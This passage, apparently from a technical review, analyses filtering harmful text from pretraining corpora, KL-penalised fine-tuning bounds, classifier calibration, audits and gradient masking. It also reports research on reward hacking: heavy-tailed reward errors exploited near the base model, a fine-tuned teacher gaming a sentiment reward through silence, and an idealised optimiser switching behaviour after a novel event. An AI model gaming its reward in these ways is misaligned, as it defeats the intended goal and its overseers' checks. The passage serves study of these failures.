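| 0.1 | 8.1% | 17% |
| 1 | 36% | 37% |
| 3 | 77% | 80% |
| 4.6 | 100% | no limit |

A model that produces nothing but harmful text can therefore be only 4.6 nats from the base model, measured over a whole text. For a 500-token text, that is less than 0.01 nats per token, which might look like a negligible change on a training chart.

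Filtering the corpus first helps, but only logarithmically. In the running example, the imperfect filter leaves the base model with a rate of 0.053%, and fine-tuning with a KL divergence of 3 nats can then raise it to 49%, instead of 77% without the filter. The simple bound becomes informative when η is below e^(−K)/2, which is about 1 in 44,000 at 10 nats and one in a billion at 20 nats.

In a successful run that rewards harmless text, the harm score lowers the harmful rate and the KL penalty preserves the rest of the distribution. The KL budget matters as a safeguard against a higher harmful rate if the score is wrong or if someone later trains the model for another purpose.

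### When the base model only imitates what we trust

Suppose that a developer trusts the cleaned corpus and trains a base model to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a fine-tuned model can be close to the base model but far from the corpus, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. For example, if the cleaned corpus contains no harmful text, and the base model and the fine-tuned model each produce it 0.1% of the time, then KL(corpus, base) is 0.001 and KL(fine-tuned, base) is zero, but KL(fine-tuned, corpus) is infinite.

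A model can have an infinite divergence and still produce harmful output only 0.1% of the time, as in this example. But further training with a KL budget of 3 nats could raise that rate to 53%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result about an idealised imitator, which predicts what trusted humans will do by averaging over every computable model of their behaviour, with more weight on models that have short programs. A second system maximises some utility function while staying close to the imitator. After an event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible utility (as estimated by the imitator's own model of the world) with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, provided the event and the utility function are both simple to describe. The upper bound on this divergence does not depend on how safely the humans behaved.

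The proof takes any program in the imitator's average and adds a clause that makes it behave as before until the event and then pursue the utility function. If the clause takes Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data doesn't change their relative weights. After the event, the imitator therefore still assigns the switch a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), and a system that makes the switch incurs a KL penalty of at most about Δ bits. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and this provably happens extremely slowly.

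The researchers also ran an experiment, because real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators. In a 256-token conversation, the open-weight base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote a student's lines and a fine-tuned version of it wrote a teacher's. The teacher was rewarded according to how positive a sentiment classifier judged the student's replies to be, and a hard limit kept its KL divergence from the base model within 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Continued silence added little after that, because a base model assigns high probability to continuing a pattern. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more turns into the conversation.

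GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat version in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat version in 84.7%. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was lower, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The researchers acknowledge that their theorem is about an unrealistic algorithm and that the experiment does not test it directly. The theorem's argument requires the behaviour to be simple because it is optimal, but silence was simple for other reasons. The result also applies only partly to harm scores, because extreme optimisation for harmless text alone should produce silence or platitudes rather than abuse, unless the classifier misses the abuse.

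KL divergence is still not a poor choice compared with the alternatives. Anything impossible under the base model stays impossible under any model at a finite KL(q, q₀). Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) does worse, because optimizing under it raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed utility. They propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted humans, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among those considered, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the humans themselves. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator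 for a large language model.

### When the score itself is wrong

A KL penalty can also fail if the errors in the reward are sometimes enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true value plus an error and consider errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, without any increase in true value.

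For example, suppose that rewards above t occur with probability 1/t³. With t = 1,000, raising the probability of such texts from one in a billion to one in a thousand increases the average reward by at least about 1, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. With t = a million, raising the probability to one in a million gives a similar gain with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. The model's output is almost unchanged, except for a very small fraction of texts with extremely high rewards.

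The outcome is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal model's true value rises without limit as β goes to zero. But independence probably fails in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but occurs only in texts of middling value. Selecting for very high rewards then finds middling texts with large errors.

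The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and scored another 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. They did not search all possible sequences, so they could not rule out heavy tails, and they warn that future reward models may have them.

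The paper points out that bounded rewards cannot cause this failure because they have no heavy tail. This applies to a harm score between 0 and 1. Using the classifier's log-odds as the reward instead removes this protection, because log-odds have no upper limit.

With a bounded score and a fixed β, the developer can get a modest guarantee on how much fine-tuning raises the true harmful rate, even if the scores are unrelated to real harm. Suppose the base model's average harm score is 0.01 and the fine-tuned model's F(q) is no higher than the base model's. As shown earlier, the fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model is then at most 0.01/β. By the two-outcome inequality, a true harmful rate of 1% can rise to at most 3.6% for β = 0.5 and 8.1% for β = 0.1, but to 36% for β = 0.01. The developer can check the condition on F(q) by sampling texts from the fine-tuned model and computing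 their probabilities under both models. The guarantee covers only the distribution of texts or prompts used in the check.

It also depends on keeping β fixed. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value, and Kwa and colleagues expect this to produce little or no true improvement when errors are heavy-tailed. With a bounded score, this practice allows as much harm as the chosen divergence permits, so a target of 3 nats again allows the 77%.

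### The 2023 experiments

The best-known comparison between changing pretraining and fine-tuning afterwards comes from Korbak and colleagues, whose conditional training results were discussed earlier. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens each. For toxicity, they used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public corpus, and toxicity scores from Detoxify, an open classifier. They ran similar experiments on personal data and on the formatting of Python code.

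They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives: filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on sentences that pass a threshold and lowers the probability of each token in the rest. Advantage-weighted regression is a version of reward-weighted regression that first subtracts the reward the model itself predicts at each token, so a sentence gets extra weight only if it scores better than expected.

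They measured harmful output by averaging Detoxify's toxicity probabilities over 4,096 samples generated without a prompt. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Ideal reweighting would need λ ≈ 2.6 to match that reduction. Filtering also did well. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially but helped little on the other two tasks, and the two reward-weighted methods improved the harm scores only slightly.

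The formula for q* suggests a reason for the weak result. For toxicity, the researchers used β = 1 in reward-weighted regression, which corresponds to λ = 1. Even with perfect scores and training, that would divide the odds of toxic text by only 2.7. They also used a batch size of 1,024 for both reward-weighted methods and 64 for the others, so the reward-weighted models received about a sixteenth as many updates on the same data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against exponential reweighting with a larger λ.

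As a rough measure of general ability, Korbak and colleagues estimated KL(GPT-3, model) from 4,096 samples of GPT-3's output. KL in this direction mainly penalises a model for giving low probability to text that GPT-3 produces. The researchers note that it also favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was. On toxicity, conditional training had the best combination of low harm and low divergence. On personal data and code, filtering reduced ability more than any other method. Part of the gap between filtering and conditional training may arise because filtering was applied to whole documents and conditional training to sentences. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak calls this an "unfortunate mismatch".

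To compare pretraining with fine-tuning, the researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and trained them on roughly the remaining tokens with each of the five methods. None matched a model that had used conditional training from the start. On personal data, the harm score was 0.0013 for conditional pretraining and 0.0018 and 0.0023 for the two fine-tuned versions. The gap was larger under attack, when InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote prompts meant to bring out personal data and refined them over ten rounds. The conditionally pretrained model took all ten rounds to reach the harm score that a fine-tuned one reached after the first. But its score was still rising after the tenth round, as were the scores for every other method.

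The fine-tuned models received feedback on at most half of the tokens, so the result may partly reflect the amount of feedback rather than its timing. Detoxify scored toxicity for both training and the final evaluation, so harm that it missed would not have shown up in either. Most importantly, these fine-tuning runs did not use the KL-penalised objective. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The objective may be hard to optimise at this scale, or the tuning may have been poor.

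More recent experiments do not settle the comparison. The experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, described earlier, varied the content and timing of pretraining data. Dymetman reports that newer fine-tuning methods can preserve variety by using a different divergence to approximate the filtered model, but the work he describes is about reasoning. To compare the two routes directly, a developer would have to pretrain one model on a corpus reweighted with λ = 2 and fine-tune another, trained on the original corpus, with β = 0.5, using the same harm scores. Both have the same optimum, so any difference in harmful output or in coverage of rare text would come from the training.

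## Setting the threshold when the classifier makes mistakes

A real classifier misses some harmful documents and flags some harmless ones. Lowering its threshold means it misses fewer harmful documents but flags more harmless ones, so the developer must decide how much harmless text to give up for a lower residual harm rate. For now, we still assume that the trained model reproduces the proportions of its corpus exactly.

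### The running example with errors

A share η(1 − recall) of the original corpus is harmful and escapes the classifier, and a share (1 − η)(1 − false-positive rate) is harmless and passes it. If the developer removes everything else, the residual harm rate is

r = η(1 − recall) / [η(1 − recall) + (1 − η)(1 − false-positive rate)]

With a base rate of 1%, a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the harmful share of the remaining documents is 0.0005/0.941, or about 0.053%. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because filtering multiplies the odds that a document is harmful, η/(1 − η), by (1 − recall)/(1 − false-positive rate), which here is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Mendu and colleagues found that 3.9% of pages in FineWeb were toxic. At that base rate, the same classifier would leave a dataset in which 0.21% of pages were toxic.

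Recall affects the residual rate of harmful text far more than the false-positive rate does. Raising recall from 95% to 97.5% halves the residual rate. Halving the false-positive rate lowers it by less than 3% of its value, and only because more harmless text remains to dilute the harmful documents the classifier missed. The false-positive rate mainly determines how much harmless text the filter discards, which here is 495 of every 10,000 documents.

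If the developer down-weights the flagged documents instead, the harmful documents the classifier missed keep their full weight. At λ = 2, the 95 flagged harmful documents count as 12.9 and the 5 missed ones count as 5. The harmless documents count as 9,472, so the residual rate is about 0.19%. The table compares this classifier with a perfect one.

| λ | Residual rate, perfect classifier | Residual rate, running example |
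|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 0.41% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.050% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.0068% | 0.060% |
| Removal | 0 | 0.053% |

No value of λ brings the harm below 0.053%, and above about λ = 3, most of the remaining harm comes from the five harmful documents the classifier missed. A graded score could do slightly better than this yes-or-no label, because a harmful document scoring just below the threshold would still be down-weighted somewhat.

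### What a calibrated score guarantees

The formula requires the classifier's recall on the actual corpus, which is hard to measure. A calibrated score avoids this problem. A score is calibrated if, among documents with any given score v, exactly a share v is harmful. If the developer keeps only the documents that score below t, the residual harm rate (the harmful share of the kept documents) equals their mean score, which is below t.

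The mean score of the kept documents is often far below the threshold. Suppose that a calibrated classifier scores 10,000 documents, giving 9,000 a score of 0.0001, 900 a score of 0.01, and 100 a score of 0.901. About 100 documents are then harmful, as in the running example. A threshold of 0.5 guarantees only that the residual rate is below 50%, but the mean score of the kept documents is 0.1%. A threshold of 0.005 also removes the middle group and lowers the mean to 0.01%. A developer with a target residual rate can therefore raise the threshold until the mean score of the kept documents reaches the target.

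Developers can also set the threshold by comparing how bad the two kinds of error are. If keeping a harmful document is c times as bad as losing a harmless one, removing a document is the better choice when its calibrated score exceeds 1/(1 + c). The threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues preferred would correspond to c ≈ 94, if their classifier was calibrated.

Both rules fail if the scores are slightly too low. Let ε be the average gap, over the whole corpus, between a document's score and the true harmful share of documents with that score. In the worst case, the entire gap lies among the kept documents and all of it understates the harm. If the developer keeps a share K of the corpus, then

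r ≤ mean kept score + ε/K

The running example keeps 94.1% of the corpus. If the mean kept score is 0.02% and the average calibration error is 0.5%, the bound on the residual rate is 0.02% + 0.5%/0.941, or about 0.55%. That is more than half the rate in the unfiltered corpus and ten times the true residual rate of 0.053%. The calibration error is 25 times the mean kept score, although an average error of half a percentage point would be very good in most uses of a classifier. To guarantee a residual rate of 0.1%, the developer would have to show an average error below about 0.075%.

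Calibration also holds only on average across documents with the same score. Among documents scored 0.001, the harmful fraction might be zero on news sites and 1 in 100 on some forum. The bound would still hold for the corpus as a whole, but not for the forum or for a model's output when a user prompts it with an opening typical of that forum.

### Why scores drift

A classifier's scores depend on the mixture of documents in its training set. Rathi and Radford, for example, trained their classifiers on an even split of medical and non-medical tokens. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of documents from two sets gives a document x the score a(x)/(a(x) + b(x)), where a(x) and b(x) are the document's probabilities in the two sets. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The data-quality illusion* to analyse filters that select high-quality text, and it also applies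 to harm classifiers. The score of a harm classifier trained this way equals the probability that a document is harmful only if half the corpus being filtered is harmful.

To convert such a score for a corpus with base rate η, one multiplies its odds by η/(1 − η). At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.5 then means a 1% chance of harm, 0.9 means 8%, and 0.99 means 50%. Unconverted scores overstate the chance of harm, so a filter that uses them errs toward removing too many documents. The error is more dangerous when a classifier is calibrated on a corpus where harm is rare and then used on one where it is common, because its scores understate the chance of harm. If 1% of documents were harmful in the first corpus and 10% are in the second, a document scored 0.001 has about a 1.1% chance of being harmful, even if harmful documents look the same in both.

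A classifier's training examples often differ from the text it has to filter, and it may have learned cues that work only in its training set. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained to recognise one high-quality collection gave higher scores to shorter texts. HarmFormer, the harm classifier that Mendu and colleagues trained on web pages, had a precision (the share of flagged items that are toxic) of 88% on similar pages but 64% on a public set of short moderation examples. Its recall was about the same on both, at 81% and 84%. Part of the drop in precision may come from a different proportion of toxic text in the second set.

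Dialect can cause a similar problem. A word that is usually an insult in one variety of English may be a friendly form of address in another, so texts with the same score can be harmful more often in one dialect than in another. Few developers report checking for this. Stranisci and Hardmeier single out Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, as an exception because its developers tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

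When another model writes the training labels, the classifier can learn that model's mistakes. Mendu and colleagues used a prompted GPT-4o to label HarmFormer's training pages. GPT-4o tended to mistake news reports of hateful statements for hateful pages, and most of HarmFormer's false positives were such reports. HarmFormer's 81% recall is also measured against GPT-4o's labels. On a hand-labelled set, GPT-4o with the same prompt found 79% of the toxic pages. If both figures carry over to the same pages, HarmFormer would catch about 64% of the pages that human experts would call toxic, plus any it catches among those GPT-4o missed.

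HarmFormer's recall also varied by type of harm, from 88% for sexual content and self-harm to 44% for hate and violence. If these figures held for Common Crawl, hate and violence would make up about 15% of the toxic pages left after filtering, up from about 5% before, a shift that developers could not detect from overall recall alone.

Nait Saada and colleagues show why a quality filter may not remove harm as a side effect. The filter's likelihood ratio favours documents that are common in the high-quality set and rare on the ordinary web, and these are not simply the documents that resemble the high-quality set. When they trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective data, accuracy on school science questions generally improved. But for most choices of high-quality set, strict selection made the models worse at predicting the high-quality text.

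Quality scores don't directly measure harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two quality filters on sentences that name people. A filter trained to prefer text like Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences, but at least 90.5% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. A second filter, based on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept 55% of all the sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text.

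### Auditing the documents that remain

The developer can read a sample of the filtered corpus instead of relying on the classifier's scores. Young (2026) argues in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* that this is one of the main attractions of cleaning a corpus, because people can read documents but nobody yet knows how to inspect a neural network and tell what it has learned.

The auditor fixes a sample size n, draws n documents at random from those that the filter kept, labels each according to the policy that defines H, and counts the harmful ones. If there are k of them, the exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate u at which a sample of n documents would contain k or fewer harmful ones exactly 5% of the time. For k = 0, this means (1 − u)^n = 0.05, so

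u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 3,000 documents contains no harmful ones, the upper bound on the true rate of harmful documents is about 0.1%, because at any higher rate such a sample would occur less than 5% of the time. This bound requires no assumptions about the classifier, but it rises quickly with the number of harmful documents found in the sample.

| Harmful documents found in 3,000 | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
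|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

The running example has a true rate of 0.053%, but it would probably fail an audit against a limit of 0.1% if the auditor sampled 3,000 documents. To pass, the sample would have to contain no harmful documents, but it would contain 1.6 on average and have only about a 20% chance of containing none. With 30,000 documents, the auditor could find up to 20 harmful ones and still report an upper bound below 0.1%, which would happen about 87% of the time. Showing that a rate is below the limit therefore takes many more labels when the rate is not far below it.

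Repeated audits weaken the guarantee. If 0.1% of documents are harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing none of them, but the chance that at least one of ten such samples contains none is 40%. A developer who changes the filter after a bad audit also needs a new sample. Because training data is measured in tokens, an auditor may prefer to draw documents with probability proportional to their length. The result then bounds the share of tokens that are in harmful documents.

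An audit can also provide a lower limit on recall. Suppose the certified rate of harmful documents among those kept in the running example is at most 0.1%, so at most 9.4 harmful documents remain from the original 10,000. If we estimate from a sample that 95 of the flagged documents are harmful, recall is at least 95/104.4, or 91%, ignoring sampling error in the estimate of 95.

#### Sampling more where the scores are high

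A uniform sample contains mostly obviously harmless documents. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the kept documents by classifier score and takes proportionally more from the high-scoring groups. Suppose that 80% of the harmful documents the classifier missed are in the highest-scoring 5% of the kept corpus. Then about 0.85% of the documents in that group are harmful, and labeling 1,000 of them would turn up eight or nine harmful ones. A uniform sample would turn up about one for every 1,900 documents labeled. The developer can study these examples to see what the classifier misses.

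To get an overall bound, the auditor computes an upper bound for each group, multiplies it by the group's share of the kept corpus and adds the results. With two groups, each bound needs 97.5% confidence for the sum to have 95%. If the auditor finds nine harmful documents among 1,000 from the top group and none among 5,000 from the rest, the two groups contribute 0.085% and 0.070%, for a total of about 0.16%. A uniform sample of 6,000 documents would typically contain three harmful ones and give a bound of 0.13%.

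Stratifying by score helps the auditor find misses, but it may not tighten the bound when the groups' results are combined in this simple way. Most of the corpus is in the low-scoring group, and the auditor can certify that group only by reading many harmless documents.

#### When the labeller makes mistakes

If the labeller recognises only a share of the harmful documents, the auditor has to divide the upper bound by that share. A prompted model that catches 79% of harmful documents, as GPT-4o did for Mendu and colleagues, would raise a bound of 0.1% to 0.13%. False alarms matter more. A labeller that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents would flag about 15 in a sample of 3,000, hiding the one or two that are really harmful. If the labeller's recall and false-positive rate are both known, the true rate is

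(flagged share − labeller's false-positive rate) / (labeller's recall − labeller's false-positive rate)

When harm is rare, the numerator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Having people check every document the labeller flags is usually better, because it removes most of the false alarms and leaves only the misses to correct for.

The labeller's recall is itself an estimate. Mendu and colleagues' hand-labelled set had only 12 toxic pages on self-harm, of which GPT-4o found 10. That is a recall of 83%, but it is consistent at 95% confidence with a true recall as low as 56%. Human labels aren't perfect either. The two experts who labelled the set had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they discussed the pages on which they disagreed.

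The auditor also needs the labeller's recall on the harmful documents that the filter missed, which are probably harder to catch than those in a general test set. If a labeller catches 79% of harmful documents in general but only half of those that got past the filter, the bound rises to 0.2%. At worst, the labeller misses the same documents as the filter. GPT-4o would be a poor labeller for auditing HarmFormer, because HarmFormer was trained on GPT-4o's labels. The same problem arises when a developer scores a finished model's output with the classifier that filtered its training data.

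### Experiments with wrong labels

Two studies deliberately varied the errors in a filter and measured how well a model predicts the unwanted kind of text. This measure is closer to capability than to the rate of harmful output.

Rathi and Radford's work on filtering medical text shows that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its filter works. On web text, their document classifier had a higher F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) than their token classifier, 0.941 versus 0.894, but token filtering removed far more medical ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data could match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, and the document-filtered model's with 1/30. The two F1 scores measure different tasks, and a document filter lets short medical passages through even when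 its labels are correct.

The researchers had no human labels for tokens, so they derived labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activations into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They labelled a token as medical if at least two medical features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one such feature was active. A small classifier trained on these labels failed to match them about 11% of the time.

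Rathi and Radford flipped that classifier's classifications at random, at various rates, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on each resulting dataset. When errors were rare, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Further increases mattered less. The running example behaves similarly. Flipping 5% of the classifications would reduce recall from 95% to 90.5% and double the residual rate, from 0.053% to 0.11%. Doubling the residual rate again, to 0.21%, would require flipping nearly 14% of them.

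Random flips may overstate the damage from a given error rate because they let through obvious medical text as readily as borderline text, whereas a trained classifier mostly misses borderline text. But a trained classifier can also miss nearly all the text on one topic, which random flips never do.

A developer with a poor classifier can still lower the threshold. Suppose this raises recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 30% in the running example. The residual rate falls to 0.014%, but the filter removes 31% of the corpus. Rathi and Radford tested this tradeoff by filtering increasing shares of the tokens. In larger models, more aggressive filters produced a better combination of poor medical prediction and good general prediction, although they also made the models somewhat worse at everything. They reason that a strict filter removes nearly all the unwanted text but leaves some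 of the wanted text, and that a sufficiently large model can learn what it needs from that remainder. This works only if the developer has enough data and compute, and if enough harmless text of each kind survives.

Imprecise labels worked better for token classifiers than for document classifiers. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the token classifiers were only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size. In another test, a small, weak classifier labelled the training data for a stronger one. The strong token classifier did better than the weak one that labelled its data, while the strong document classifier did worse. One possible reason is that errors on individual tokens are more varied and average out, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

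#### Containing the misses

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method meant to limit what a model learns from unwanted documents that the classifier misses. The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Documents that the classifier confidently labels as unwanted update only this part. For some documents that it confidently labels as acceptable, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other documents, including the missed ones, update the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

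Once the reserved part of the model specialises in the unwanted subject, documents on that subject that the classifier misses should mostly change that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured the size of the updates in a trained model and found that this was largely true.

The main test used simple children's stories in English and Spanish translation, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The researchers knew the language of every story, so they could set the classifier's recall exactly. With ordinary filtering, a 64-million-parameter model quickly became better at predicting Spanish once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. With gradient masking, the model improved much more slowly. When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model trained with gradient masking learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000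 tokens, less than 1% of the missed amount. For ordinary filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, since the model trains on the missed text in the usual way.

Shilov and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall and false-positive rate together. Gradient masking removed Spanish better than filtering at almost every setting below perfect recall, especially when recall was between 40% and 80%. But it usually left the model worse at English than filtering did, particularly when the classifier was good. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish text, the gradient-masked model finished training with about the same English loss as a filtered model had after 80% of training. Gradient masking is therefore most attractive when the classifier is poor and some lost performance is acceptable.

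The researchers call the experiments a proof of concept, since even their largest model had only 254 million parameters. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than threats are from ordinary angry writing. Because the method trains the model on all the harmful text, the residual harm rate of the corpus no longer describes what the finished model has learned. To bound harmful output, the developer has to rely on measurements of the model.

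### Filtering the corpus repeatedly

Young proposes a way to reduce misses without a better classifier. A developer trains a model on the corpus, has it score each document against a written policy, removes the documents with high scores, trains a new model on the rest, and repeats. If every round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, (1 − p)^n of the original harmful documents are left after n rounds. In the running example, the number of harmful documents would fall from 100 to 5, then 0.25, then 0.0125. If false alarms were also independent between rounds, three rounds would remove 14% of the harmless text.

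The formula is correct, but it relies on the very strong assumption that misses are independent between rounds. For p to stay constant, the harmful documents missed in one round must be as easy to catch in the next as harmful documents were at the start. Running the same classifier again with the same threshold removes nothing, because every remaining document has already passed.

Suppose instead that 4 of the 100 harmful documents use coded language that no model in the series recognises, and that each round catches about 99% of the others. The first round leaves 5 documents, as before. The second leaves just over 4, and later rounds never remove the 4 coded ones. With the same false-positive rate, the residual rate falls from 0.053% after the first round to about 0.045% after the second, then slowly rises as further rounds remove harmless documents.

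The classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier compared provide some evidence about whether different classifiers miss harmful sentences independently. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences, and Dolma's classifier flagged 77% of them, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of those that Dolma's classifier found. If all three made independent misses and no false alarms, the overlap between any two would give an estimate of the total number of harmful sentences. For example, if profanity-check's 2,155 sentences are 90% of the total, the total is about 2,400. The other two pairs imply about 3,400 and 6,000. These estimates are too far apart for the assumptions to hold, so the classifiers' misses are related, many of their flags are false alarms, or both.

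The low overlap between profanity-check and Dolma's classifier also suggests that combining different classifiers would catch more than repeating one, whereas Young's series of models would differ only in how much filtered text they had seen. They might even get worse at recognising harmful text, since in the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the model with the least exposure to toxic text was the worst at recognising it. Young expects openly harmful text to stand out as unusual to a model trained on clean data, but acknowledges that this is untested, and the paper reports no experiments.

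Young also proves that the process must eventually stop, because each round can only remove documents from a finite corpus. The proof doesn't limit how much harm remains, since a model that approves every document stops the process immediately. Young gives a more modest but better argument for a second round. If the first round catches 80% of the harmful documents and the second catches half of the rest, together they remove 90%. An audit after each round would show whether another is worthwhile.

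### What over-removal costs

False alarms cluster around certain subjects. HarmFormer's were mainly news reports, so a corpus filtered with it would lose factual accounts of attacks and abuse as well as text that promotes them. Losing a random 5% of the harmless documents would matter little, since web corpora are large and a developer can often replace what was lost.

Filters also remove text about some groups at a higher rate. Each of the five word lists and toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed mentions of a group of women at the highest rate. Dolma's classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.7% of mentions of women from post-colonial backgrounds, compared with 0.3% for men of either background. The effect on the overall balance is small. Even the banned-word list with the largest gap, described earlier, would reduce mentions of Western women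 only from about 26.0 to 25.5 for every 100 mentions of Western men.

The loss is more noticeable for particular subjects. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, and among post-colonial women "model" was one of the most affected, although neither is among the most common occupations for its group in the unfiltered text. The five most frequent matches for a word list based on hate speech included "slave" and "married to", so that list would remove some history and biography. The study covers only people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and does not measure the effect on texts that mention a group without naming anyone.

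Removing dangerous knowledge also makes a model worse in neighbouring fields. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each model's losses as a compute penalty. A penalty of 7% means an unfiltered model could have done as well with 7% less compute, and a negative penalty means the filtered model did better.

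| Method | Biology | Neighbouring fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one, but did much more damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring fields. Both filters improved general knowledge because the researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so the filtered models saw more text on other subjects. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks would miss the damage done by the strict filter.

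Young offers a theoretical limit on such losses, claiming that filtering always keeps at least a share 1 − S × B/U of the useful documents, where S is the share of harmful documents removed, B is the number of documents that are both harmful and useful, and U is the number of useful documents. The claim is false as stated. Deleting the whole corpus makes S equal to 1 and leaves no useful documents, but the formula still gives a positive share whenever B is smaller than U. The proof leaves out false positives, which account for all of the harmless text lost in the running example.

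A developer can recover much of the harmless text lost to filtering by running a slower, more accurate classifier on only the flagged documents, which make up 5.9% of the corpus. Suppose this classifier clears 80% of the harmless documents and 2% of the harmful ones. Harmless documents lost then fall from 495 to 99 per 10,000 in the corpus, while the residual harm rate rises from 0.053% to 0.070%.

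## From a cleaned corpus to a trained model

So far we have mostly assumed that a trained model reproduces the proportions of its corpus exactly, so that a residual harm rate of 0.053% gives the same rate of harmful output. A real model trains on finitely many documents and matches their distribution only approximately. Let p be the distribution of cleaned documents and q the distribution of the model's output. Let ε be the KL divergence from p to q in nats per document, which pretraining is meant to reduce. Only a very small ε guarantees that the model won't produce much more harmful text than the corpus contains.

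### The direct bound

Suppose that the cleaned distribution contains no harmful text, and let h be the model's harmful output rate. Sorting texts into harmful and harmless cannot increase a KL divergence. The cleaned distribution gives the harmless class a probability of 1 and the model gives it 1 − h, so the two-class divergence is −ln(1 − h). This is at most ε, and therefore

h ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

This bound is the tightest possible given only ε, because a model that produces harmful text with probability h, and otherwise samples from p, has a divergence of exactly −ln(1 − h). When ε is small, the bound is roughly ε, so guaranteeing that the probability of harmful text is at most 0.1% requires a divergence of about 0.001 nats per document.

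If a share r of the cleaned distribution is still harmful, the model's rate can exceed r by at most the total variation distance between p and q, since that is the largest gap in any event's probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this distance to √(ε/2), so

h ≤ r + √(ε/2)

The square root makes this bound loose when harm is rare. Solving the two-class inequality r ln(r/h) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − h)) ≤ ε numerically gives a tighter bound. The table shows all three for 500-token documents, with the running example's residual rate of 0.053% in the last two columns.

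| Divergence per token | Per document (ε) | Limit with no harm in corpus | Limit with 0.053% harm | Simple bound with 0.053% harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | no limit |
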